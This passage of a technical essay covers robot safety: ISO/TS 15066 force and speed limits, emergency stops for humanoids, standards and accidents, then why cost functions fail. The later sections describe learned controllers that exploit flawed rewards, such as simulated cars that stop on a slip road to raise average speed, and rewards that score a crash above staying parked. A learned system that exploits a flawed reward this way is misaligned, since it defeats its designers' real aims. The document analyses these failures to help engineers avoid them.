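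A persistent sensor error, such as a bias, is therefore more likely to cause a hard blow than random noise of the same size. In a leg that carries the robot's weight, the same torque moves the body instead of the foot, and the robot may fall.

### The contact model

Limits on contact usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Its "power and force limiting" mode allows a robot to touch a person if the force and pressure stay below the limits for the part of the body it touches.

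In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace these limits partly to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes before injury. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

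To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The first mass, m_R, represents the robot and the second, m_H, the body part. The spring represents the tissue and has stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v, and the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is

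½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

and the spring stores all of it. A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k), so the peak force is

F = v·√(k·μ)

and the highest speed that keeps it within a limit F_max is

v_max = F_max/√(k·μ)

The two masses are "effective" masses, meaning the share of the robot's or the body's mass that takes part in the collision. A typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 counts it as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull it away. For the robot, the specification uses the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts.

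### A blow to the hand

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, applied the formula to the UR10e, an arm designed to work near people. Its moving parts weigh about 30 kg, so its effective mass without a payload is 15 kg. For the back of the hand, they used a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a limit of 280 N during the first half second. They assumed that the hand could not move away, as when it rests against a table. In that case m_H is in effect infinite and μ equals m_R, so the highest permissible speed is

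280/√(75,000 × 15) = 0.26 m/s

At that speed, the arm takes almost four seconds to travel a metre. The table shows the model's results for half and double that speed.

| Arm speed | Peak force | Energy | Compression of the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 m/s | 140 N | 0.13 J | 1.9 mm |
| 0.26 m/s | 280 N | 0.52 J | 3.7 mm |
| 0.53 m/s | 560 N | 2.1 J | 7.5 mm |

Doubling the impact speed, v, doubles the force and quadruples the energy. This is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so an arm within its own speed limit can still strike too hard if the person is moving towards it.

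The arm may move faster if the body part it hits can recoil. With an effective mass of 2 kg and the same stiffness and force limit, the permissible speed rises to 0.77 m/s. Softer tissue also permits a higher speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates 0.50 m/s for a 23.9 kg arm striking the chest, where the force limit is only 240 N but the tissue is a third as stiff as the back of the hand. The specification sets the energy limit for contact with the head at zero.

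The chest speed limit assumes a contact area of 1 cm². Because the underlying limit is on pressure, the speed limit falls in proportion to the area. If the arm held a tool with a 0.1 cm² tip, the speed limit would drop from 0.50 to 0.05 m/s.

If the arm traps the hand, the force limit after half a second is 140 N, from which Svarny and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of 0.13 m/s. But the calculation includes only the energy that the arm brings into the collision, and a motor that is still following a wrong command keeps pushing. A steady push of 250 N exceeds the limit however slowly the arm was moving at contact, so a robot near people needs a limit on force as well as speed.

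The model is also only approximate. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots under various settings, and in some cases an arm could move at up to four times the calculated speed without exceeding the force limit. But the calculated speed can also be too high. Zanella and colleagues point out that this happens wherever the arm's true effective mass, which depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, exceeds the specification's estimate. Engineers therefore need to measure the forces on the actual robot doing its actual task.

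### Limits outside the network

A designer can add a separate layer between the network and the motors that keeps the arm within speed and force limits, whatever the network commands. According to the model, a UR10e capped at 0.26 m/s cannot strike a resting hand with more than 280 N, even if its controller has a very large Lipschitz constant.

The UR10e comes with four safety presets, and Svarny and colleagues tested two of them.

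| Limit | Second strictest preset | Least strict preset |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 0.75 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| Tool force | 120 N | 250 N |
| Power | 200 W | 1,000 W |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.3 m | 2 m |

The stricter preset keeps the pushing force below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. But at 0.75 m/s, the model gives a peak force of about 800 N on a hand that cannot move away, so choosing a preset does not replace calculating the force. A general speed rule does not replace it either. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. For the UR10e, that speed is just within the limit for a brief blow to a resting hand, but almost twice the limit for a trapped one.

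Other arms stop when they detect an outside force. The KUKA iiwa in the same tests could stop when a collision produced more than 10 N·m of torque at a joint. Reaching that threshold takes a push of 12.5 N at 80 cm from the joint's axis, but 100 N at 10 cm.

A third approach limits energy with an energy tank, which is a running budget in software. The controller's commands draw energy from the tank, and when it is empty the controller cannot add more to the arm. If the budget is 0.52 J and nothing refills it, a 15 kg arm that starts at rest cannot exceed 0.26 m/s, ignoring gravity. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses a tank to enforce the specification's energy limit directly, because the speed formula usually assumes too large a mass for the robot. Zanella and colleagues warn that a tank with too large a budget has no effect until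 it runs out. They also argue for limiting power, since a robot that releases a permitted amount of energy very quickly can still make sudden, hazardous movements.

Speed limits slow a robot even when nobody is near. Designers can let it speed up when people are far away, but then its safety depends on detecting them, and an error in the estimated distance can leave the arm moving too fast. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations avoid this problem because they are designed for the worst case.

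The limits are also easier to enforce on a fixed arm than on a walking robot. A fixed arm can calculate its tool's speed from its joint encoders alone, and their errors are small. The speed of a humanoid's hand relative to a bystander also depends on how fast the body is moving, which the robot has to estimate. A walking robot may also need a fast, forceful step to avoid falling, and a limit low enough to make every leg movement harmless could prevent that step.

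### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

On a fixed arm, an emergency stop can cut the motors' power immediately (Stop Category 0), and brakes then hold the joints. In Category 1, the motors bring the robot to a halt before the power goes off. In Category 2, the power stays on after the halt, and a safety system checks that the robot does not move. A locked arm can still keep a hand trapped, but it does not start a new movement.

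A humanoid that loses power while walking falls over. Suppose it weighs 60 kg and topples like a rigid pole 1.4 m tall. Its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, which releases about 410 J, and the top of its head hits the floor at about 6.4 m/s. If it lands on someone, only part of that energy goes into the person's body, but the total is almost 800 times the 0.52 J limit for a blow to a resting hand. The energy comes from gravity, so limiting the motors' speed or power cannot remove it.

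*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore proposes that the emergency stop start a fallback controller, which keeps the robot balanced while bringing it to a safe posture. A second network estimates whether the robot could stop safely from its current state. The system ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

A humanoid robot cannot always stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) explains that forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall during a fast run, a sharp turn or a moment with both feet off the ground. Its system chooses between the two. In simulation, its stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states that differed from its training data and failed from the other 6,500 or so.

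A controller that balances the robot during a stop also needs an estimate of the robot's tilt. If a wrong estimate caused the emergency, this controller may receive the same one. It therefore needs to tolerate input errors at least as well as the controller it replaces, or use separate sensors.

### What the standards require

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The first part covers the robot's design. ISO (2025) excludes uses where the public has access, such as service robots and consumer products. The second part covers the complete installation and includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. Zanella and colleagues note that the revised standard no longer classifies a robot as collaborative by design, only an application, so the same arm may be acceptable with a soft gripper but not with a blade.

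*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that these documents assume a robot is safe once it has no power. In the humanoid work cell the paper describes, the emergency stop deliberately left the power on. Existing standards applied directly to the parts of the system that detected a hazard and decided to stop the robot, but only partly to the robot's reaction, because no machinery standard governs how a legged robot comes to a halt.

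ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft, is meant to fill this gap. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It does not cover homes and other non-industrial settings, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely.

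The draft ISO safety standard for humanoid robots has a target publication date of about May 2028, according to Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She names falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards. Novanta, a company in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the standard aims to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means.

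The scopes of ISO 10218-1:2025 and the ISO 25785-1 draft do not mention a test of how much a controller's commands change when its observations are slightly wrong. The contact limits apply to the robot's speed and force, whatever produced them, so a fixed arm with a very sensitive controller could meet them if a separate layer limited its speed. That is a reasonable way to regulate an arm, but it does not show whether a walking robot will stay upright when its tilt estimate is 3° wrong. A standard that sets only outcomes could still require such a test, for example by making the robot walk with deliberate sensor errors.

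Such a test might also come from national standards. A draft Chinese plan for humanoid standards includes methods for testing and evaluating the robots' abilities, according to Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia "100 standard" da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026). In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standardisation.

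### What do reported accidents show?

Accident reports are weak evidence about input sensitivity because they rarely include the controller's inputs and commands. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old employee had adjusted a sensor in an industrial robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment. The employee watched two complete cycles without incident, then entered one robot's area during the third. The arm moved down and pushed the employee's head onto a jig, a device that holds workpieces, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull.

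The arm appears to have been repeating its normal cycle. The account describes no erratic command, and nothing in it suggests that the controller overreacted to a sensor error. The case shows that a correct, repeatable movement can kill if it traps someone, and that a controller less sensitive to input errors would not have helped.

Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* reports on a more recent video, in which a customer in a Russian shop pushed a humanoid robot. The robot staggered, paused, then moved towards him while swinging its arms and legs, and several people had to force it to the floor. No injuries were reported, and neither the manufacturer nor an investigator had given a cause. The video is not evidence that input sensitivity was to blame, because a poor response to the push, a sensor fault or a pre-programmed routine could all look like this.

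The incident does illustrate the problem with emergency stops. Cutting the power could have dropped the robot onto a customer, but leaving it on let the arms and legs keep swinging. A barrier that kept customers away would have reduced both risks.

### Damage to the robot

An erratic controller can damage a robot even if the robot never touches anyone. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. If the torque alternates between +10 and −10 N·m, the average torque is zero and the limb hardly moves. But the square of the current is the same in both directions, so the motor heats up as much as it would under a steady 10 N·m. At 50 commands per second, the torque can reverse 180,000 times an hour, and each reversal can knock the gear teeth against each other.

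Erratic commands can greatly increase the current a robot draws. Mysore and colleagues' quadrotor drew an average of 4.9 amperes in flight with networks trained for both input and temporal smoothness, compared with 22.9 with Neuroflight. They therefore report an almost 80% cut in power consumption. A 1.5 ampere-hour battery would last about 18 minutes at the lower current and 4 minutes at the higher. Mysore and colleagues also report much less heating and wear in the motors, although the figure they measured was current.

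Networks trained only for input smoothness drew 4.6 amperes, and those trained only for temporal smoothness drew 7.6. Most of the reduction in current therefore appeared with either kind of smoothness alone, but the new networks also had a simpler reward than Neuroflight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness. The smoother networks also followed the pilot less accurately than Neuroflight.

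Rough commands can also make a robot unusable before any part wears out. Mysore and colleagues found that only a handful of the networks trained with the Neuroflight method could fly the real drone safely, while all those trained for both kinds of smoothness could.

However, smoothness does not limit the size of a command. Yu and Lee (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, trained simulated drones with the same two smoothness penalties and found that the controllers still occasionally commanded excessive thrust. A command that rises gradually to full power incurs little of either penalty. Yu and Lee therefore added a third penalty on the distance between each command and the one needed to hover, which is about 5.3 N of thrust per rotor for their 2.15 kg drone. Such a penalty makes extreme commands less likely but does not rule them out,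 so the motors still need a hard limit.

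## Why can the designer not simply write safety into the cost function?

A designer who wants a robot to avoid falling or hitting people can add a penalty for those events to the cost function. This helps only if the penalty is the right size and the events occur often enough in training. A cost function combines many aims in one number. It averages a rare accident with many good runs, and it usually scores what a simulator can measure instead of what people want. Designers also tend to adjust its weights by trial and error on a single task. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from driving research and simple games, so it applies only indirectly to walking robots.

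### Many aims on one scale

Training compares controllers by a single score, so the designer has to decide how to weigh each aim against the others. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes this problem for driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and does not change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write a reward function for driving well.

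*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) adds fuel use, wear, passenger comfort, traffic law and pollution to the list. It also points out that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these aims differently, and that the right weights may vary between regions. The paper examines the rewards in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail.

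In one test, Knox and colleagues compared two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way: a car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, or it stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. This can happen when the crash penalty looks large by itself but is small compared with the reward for progress. If a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 40 for a crash, crashing after 5 km scores 10, while staying parked scores 0.

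A designer can run this kind of check on any reward without training a controller. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the check into a metric of how well a reward's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

Fixed weights also cause trouble when the right trade-off depends on the situation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts driving aims into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and criticises published reward functions for how they combine these aims and for ignoring the driving context. For example, a penalty on hard braking makes sense on an empty road but discourages a car from stopping for a child.

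A cost function gives zero weight to any aim the designer leaves out. Knox and colleagues note that a car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may learn to accelerate harshly. Counting an aim more than once is a subtler mistake. Suppose a walking robot's reward has separate penalties for tilting, for touching the ground with its body and for ending the run early. A fall triggers all three, so a designer who adjusts one of them may not know the total penalty for a fall.

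### Rare accidents in an average

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average return, so an accident counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a robot can learn either a fast gait that earns 1.5 points per step or a careful one that earns 1.4. A full run lasts 1,000 steps. The careful gait never falls and scores 1,400. The fast gait falls in 5% of runs, on average halfway through, and each fall ends the run and costs a penalty of 200. Its average score is

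0.95 × 1,500 + 0.05 × (750 − 200) = 1,452.5

The fast gait scores higher on average than the careful one, although it falls once in every 20 runs. Each fall lowers the robot's score by 950 points, of which 750 are reward it can no longer earn and 200 are the penalty for falling. The careful gait would score higher only if that penalty exceeded 1,250 points.

The penalty has to be larger when falls are rarer. If the fast gait falls with probability p and the penalty is P, its average score is 1,500 − p·(750 + P), so the careful gait has the higher average only if P is greater than 100/p − 750. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the fast gait's average score with a standard error of 50 points, assuming every fall happens exactly halfway through the run.

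| Runs that end in a fall | Penalty needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,250 | 76 |
| 1% | 9,250 | About 400 |
| 0.1% | 99,250 | About 4,000 |

Rare falls also make training noisier. Rudin and colleagues collected about 98,000 steps between updates of their walking controller, the equivalent of 98 full runs. If 0.1% of runs ended in a fall, only about one update in ten would include one, and with it a single enormous penalty. The other nine would push the controller towards the fast gait.

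Discounting raises the required penalty further. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, a robot that falls loses only about 140 points of reward instead of 750. For a long run with the same risk of falling at each step as in the 5% example, the penalty then has to exceed about 1,800.

A huge penalty for falling can stop the robot from learning to walk at all. Early in training, a robot might fall in 90% of its runs. With a penalty of 9,250, an attempt to walk would score −7,500 on average, while standing still would score 0. To address this problem, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the controller improves, or starting from a controller that already performs reasonably well. Both suggestions still require the designer to know the proper value.

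To find out what risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues look for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. Suppose a 10 km trip scores 100 if it succeeds and −10 if the car crashes halfway, and staying parked scores 0. This reward passes the earlier test, because the crash scores less than staying parked. If p is the probability of success, driving breaks even when

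100p − 10(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/11, or one successful trip for every ten crashes. The car then covers 60 km for every ten crashes, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 6 km or so.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. The strictest of the nine published rewards would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

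The reward for the two gaits also does poorly on this test. With a penalty of 200, the fast gait outscores the careful one as long as it falls in fewer than 10.5% of runs. A robot that fell halfway through every run would still score 550, more than one that stood still.

Some researchers train on the worst runs instead of the average, which gives rare falls more weight. But the falls still have to occur in training, and the adversarial tests on ANYmal showed that random disturbances may seldom produce them.

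### Measurable stand-ins

A simulator can calculate a robot's speed, torque and tilt, but not whether a bystander would consider its movement safe. Designers therefore reward something measurable that usually accompanies safe movement. This can fail when the controller learns behaviour that raises the score without making its movement safer.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They defined a "true" reward for each task, trained controllers on the flawed rewards, and scored each controller on both. Depending on the task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. The table shows whether the true score fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell abruptly.

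| Task | Flaw in the stand-in | True score fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
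| Riverraid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Cost of treatment left out | Yes | No |

A reasonable measure can go wrong, as average speed did when it replaced travel time for a network controlling cars that were trying to join a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but large networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose 19 cars on the highway drive at 25 m/s, but all 20 drive at 22 m/s if one more car merges. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 22 to 23.75 m/s, even though its passengers never arrive.

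Changes other than a larger network also widened the gap between the two scores. With finer control over the cars' acceleration, the stand-in score stayed about the same and the true score fell. In Riverraid, when the stand-in score gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. In most cases the two scores were strongly correlated, so a designer who checked only their correlation would have missed the problem.

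Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. The four harmless cases also show that a flawed stand-in reward can still produce acceptable behaviour. The abrupt drops are more worrying for a robot designer, because a reward that worked with a small network may fail with a larger one with little warning.

Designers also reward behaviour that they expect to lead to good results, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers. Some rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, and others discouraged them from changing lanes. Both behaviours are sensible, but a car sometimes needs to change lanes to get away from an unpredictable driver. In one of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their car took worse lines around the track because it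 always tried to stay in the centre.

Some forms of shaping are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can give every state s a value Φ(s) and add

γ·Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

to the reward at each step without changing which controller is best. Over a run, the intermediate values cancel, so the robot cannot collect extra reward by going in circles. If it earns a point for moving a metre closer to its goal, it loses about a point for moving back. A reward that pays for each metre forward but charges nothing for retreating lacks this protection, and a robot can earn more by circling than by arriving. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, none described the shaping separately from the real aim or discussed whether it was safe in this sense.

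### A low walking reward is not the same as a fall

An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that the walking reward can be a poor measure of safety. The adversary that toppled ANYmal in their tests had its own reward, which subtracted a point for every step the robot stayed up and added smaller amounts for tilting the body, shaking it and pushing motors past their torque limits. Shi and colleagues compared this with the usual approach in adversarial training, which gives the adversary the negative of the robot's reward. For this comparison, they reversed the sign of the walking reward of Rudin and colleagues.

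| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to cause falls | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walking reward | 320 | No |
| Designed reward without the penalty for staying up | 280 | No |
| Designed reward without tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Designed reward without torque | 720 | Yes |

The adversary with the reversed walking reward made the robot follow its speed command badly and use more torque, but did not make it fall. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall gives a reward of zero, while bad walking keeps incurring penalties. Suppose bad walking scores −0.5 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the adversary gains 500 points. If it topples the robot after 100 steps, it gains only 50, so its best strategy is to keep the robot upright and walking badly.

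Training on the same numbers could also teach a robot to fall. A robot that walks badly for 1,000 steps would score −500, and one that falls after 100 would score −50, so training would favour falling until the robot walked well enough to earn a positive reward. Designers can avoid this by adding a large penalty for falling or a bonus for staying up, but they then have to choose its size.

The comparison covered only one family of rewards on one simulated robot, and the adversary might have toppled the robot under a differently weighted walking reward. It still shows that a change in the walking score is an unreliable measure of danger. A tester who searches for the input errors that reduce the score most may find those that make the robot slow and inefficient, and miss those that knock it over.

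### Weights tuned on one task

Most designers choose the weights by training a controller, watching what it does and changing the reward. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

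Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for a simple game. A character moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

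A reward of one point for each step without hunger expresses the aim exactly, and any of the algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping anyway. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore written a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

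Booth and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to participants judging how good each state was by itself, without considering how the rewards would add up. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best strategy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. A character that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at most steps, while one that sets off for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose a point at every step until it gets back to the water.

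A reward can also work with the algorithm the designer used but fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained controllers with 107 rewards and four algorithms. One reward produced an average score of 232,055 with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. When they ranked the rewards by how well each algorithm did with them, the rankings were nearly unrelated for every pair of algorithms (correlations between −0.08 and 0.13) except PPO and A2C (0.25). Changing a single setting had a similar effect. When they ranked 5,196 rewards using one algorithm, the rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07.

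The participants made this kind of mistake too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure is strict, because a designer who plans to use only one algorithm may not care how the reward works with the others. The experiment also covered only one game, and most participants were students who had an hour. A robotics team has much more time, but it must choose more than four numbers, and conditions on the physical robot differ from those it tuned them for.

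A designer checks a reward against the situations in training, but the same reward may lead to bad behaviour on a new type of terrain, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, so that a robot can act cautiously where that evidence is weak.

Testing a reward function in the hardest situations first may not reveal its flaws. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a way to search for the test scenes most useful for correcting a driving reward. One scene it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars. A standard measure of difficulty rated the scene as easy, but the reward made the self-driving car crash there. In experiments with simulated designers, scenes chosen this way led to better rewards than random or difficult scenes.

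A designer can also use a language model to do the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several such methods, including REvolve, which improves rewards with human feedback, and RF-Agent, which searches through a tree of candidates. A language model can try far more rewards than a person, but someone still has to decide how to judge the results. If the judgement depends on runs in one simulator, a longer search may fit the reward more closely to that simulator. If people or image-reading models judge videos of the runs, they may favour smooth-looking motion, which a controller can produce even when it is very sensitive to its inputs.

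### Penalising changes in the action

The most direct way to write smoothness into a reward is to penalise each change in the action:

r = r_task − w·‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

Here r_task is the rest of the reward and w is the weight of the penalty. The walking reward of Rudin and colleagues includes such a penalty. The designer no longer relies on the main reward to produce steady commands, but must also choose w, which raises the same difficulties as choosing the other weights.

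The right value of w depends on the other terms in the cost function. Suppose a jittery controller follows the speed command 2% better than a steady one, but loses 0.05 points per step to the jitter penalty. If perfect speed tracking earns 1 point per step, the jittery controller gains 0.02 points from better tracking and loses 0.05, so the steady controller scores higher. If a designer later raises the tracking reward to 10 points to make the robot follow commands more closely, the jittery controller gains 0.2 points and still loses 0.05, so it now scores higher even though the penalty has not changed.

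Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) object in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* that such a penalty changes the original aim, needs tuning for each task and does not guarantee a smooth controller. It is not a safe form of shaping, because the penalties for successive changes do not cancel. A robot that makes a quick corrective step and then returns to its normal gait is penalized twice, once for each change. If w is too high, the best-scoring controller may correct too little to keep the robot upright.

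The penalty also depends only on the actions the robot takes. As Ahn and colleagues explain, it therefore limits the controller's slope only along the robot's path, and the wheeled robot would incur no penalty while it stayed exactly on its line.

Part of the penalty comes from exploration noise rather than the controller's slope. During training, many algorithms add random noise to each action so that the robot tries new movements. If the noise on each of 12 joint targets has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared distance between two successive actions is 2 × 12 × 0.25 = 6, even if the controller's intended action never changes. The penalty therefore discourages exploration, and a large penalty may lead the algorithm to stop exploring before it finds a good gait.

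In some tasks, the penalty may increase oscillation. Ahn and colleagues write that earlier studies reported this effect when designers combined such penalties with sparse rewards, which give points only for rare events such as completing a task. Walking rewards usually give points at every step, so the finding may not apply to walking.

Despite these drawbacks, penalties of this kind are "widely adopted", according to Kobayashi and Yamanaka, who add that the results depend heavily on the other reward terms and are rarely sufficient. Still, a designer can add such a penalty with a single line of code, and it works with any algorithm that learns from a reward and any type of network. It also has a physical meaning, since rapid changes in the action can heat motors and wear out gears. If the designer sets the weight from the actual cost of that damage, the penalty represents a real aim of the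 task.

The penalty in the reward may also reduce sensitivity to sensor errors indirectly, because the inequality that Ahn and colleagues proved for successive actions applies to any controller, however it became smooth. For more direct control, a designer can put the penalty on the controller itself instead of in the reward.

### A correct cost can still give a fragile controller

Even a cost function that expresses the task perfectly does not guarantee a robust controller. The clearest proof comes from linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method that long predates modern robot learning. It assumes that the machine's dynamics are linear, the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and commands, and the noise is random with a known strength. Under these assumptions, engineers can calculate the controller with the lowest average cost, which estimates the state from noisy readings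 and multiplies the estimate by fixed gains.

If such a controller could measure every part of the state perfectly, it would have a guaranteed stability margin, meaning that the real machine could differ from the model by a certain amount without becoming unstable. For example, the machine could respond to commands half as strongly as the model predicts, or many times more strongly. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (John Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

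Doyle's example is an unstable machine with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + n

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + n

Here u is the command and n is a random disturbance. The only sensor measures x₁, with some noise. The cost is the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where a larger q means that keeping the state small matters more than saving effort. Let σ be the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The gains of the optimal controller and its estimator are then

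f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now suppose the machine responds to each command m times as strongly as the model predicts. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f·d)

If q and σ are both 100, f and d are both about 12.2 and the limit is 1.0067, so a response 0.7% stronger than expected makes the machine unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. The margin shrinks toward zero as q and σ increase, even though the controller remains optimal for its cost and model.

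The same limit applies if the machine is exactly as expected but the sensor reads m times the true value, because a scaling error has the same effect anywhere in the loop. In the first case, a sensor that reads 0.7% too high would destabilise the optimal controller. The cost function is correct, but it measures average performance with a perfectly calibrated sensor and ignores what happens when the calibration is off.

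Doyle chose the example to prove that no general guarantee exists, but many LQG controllers have comfortable margins. Engineers can check a linear controller's margin and adjust the design if it is too small, but they have no comparably simple formula for a learned controller. Reinforcement learning also searches for the controller that scores best in a particular simulator, so even a perfect search with a perfect reward could produce a controller that depends on details of that simulator. Varying the sensors' calibration during training would help, because a controller that fails when a reading is 0.7% too high would then lose reward.

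### Copying an expert instead

Imitation learning is the usual way to avoid writing a cost function. Chaudhary and Ravindran recommend it partly because cost functions "tend to be grossly mis-specified". A person who cannot state the right trade-off between speed and caution may still be able to demonstrate it.

Abbeel and Ng used this idea in their 2004 work. They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as collisions and time spent in each lane. Let μ be the list of feature totals, discounted and averaged over many runs, with μ_E for the expert and μ_π for the learned controller. If w is the list of true weights and its length is at most 1, the difference between the two scores is

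|w·μ_π − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ_π − μ_E‖

A controller whose totals are within 0.1 of the expert's therefore scores within 0.1 of the expert, whatever the weights are. The designer does not need to know the weights, but still has to choose features that include everything that matters.

This guarantee covers runs under the conditions of the demonstrations and does not limit the controller's response to a wrong reading. Suppose an expert drives the wheeled robot along its line without leaving it. A controller that steers gently in response to an offset and one that steers almost as hard as it can at 2 mm would both match the demonstration perfectly, with identical feature totals. The recordings contain no example of what to do at 2 mm, so the training procedure, not the expert, determines the slope there.

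Demonstrations in which the expert corrects small deviations would supply some of the missing examples. But they would record how the expert responds to real deviations, not to false sensor readings. A human demonstrator also sees the scene directly, so the robot's sensor errors do not affect the demonstrated action.

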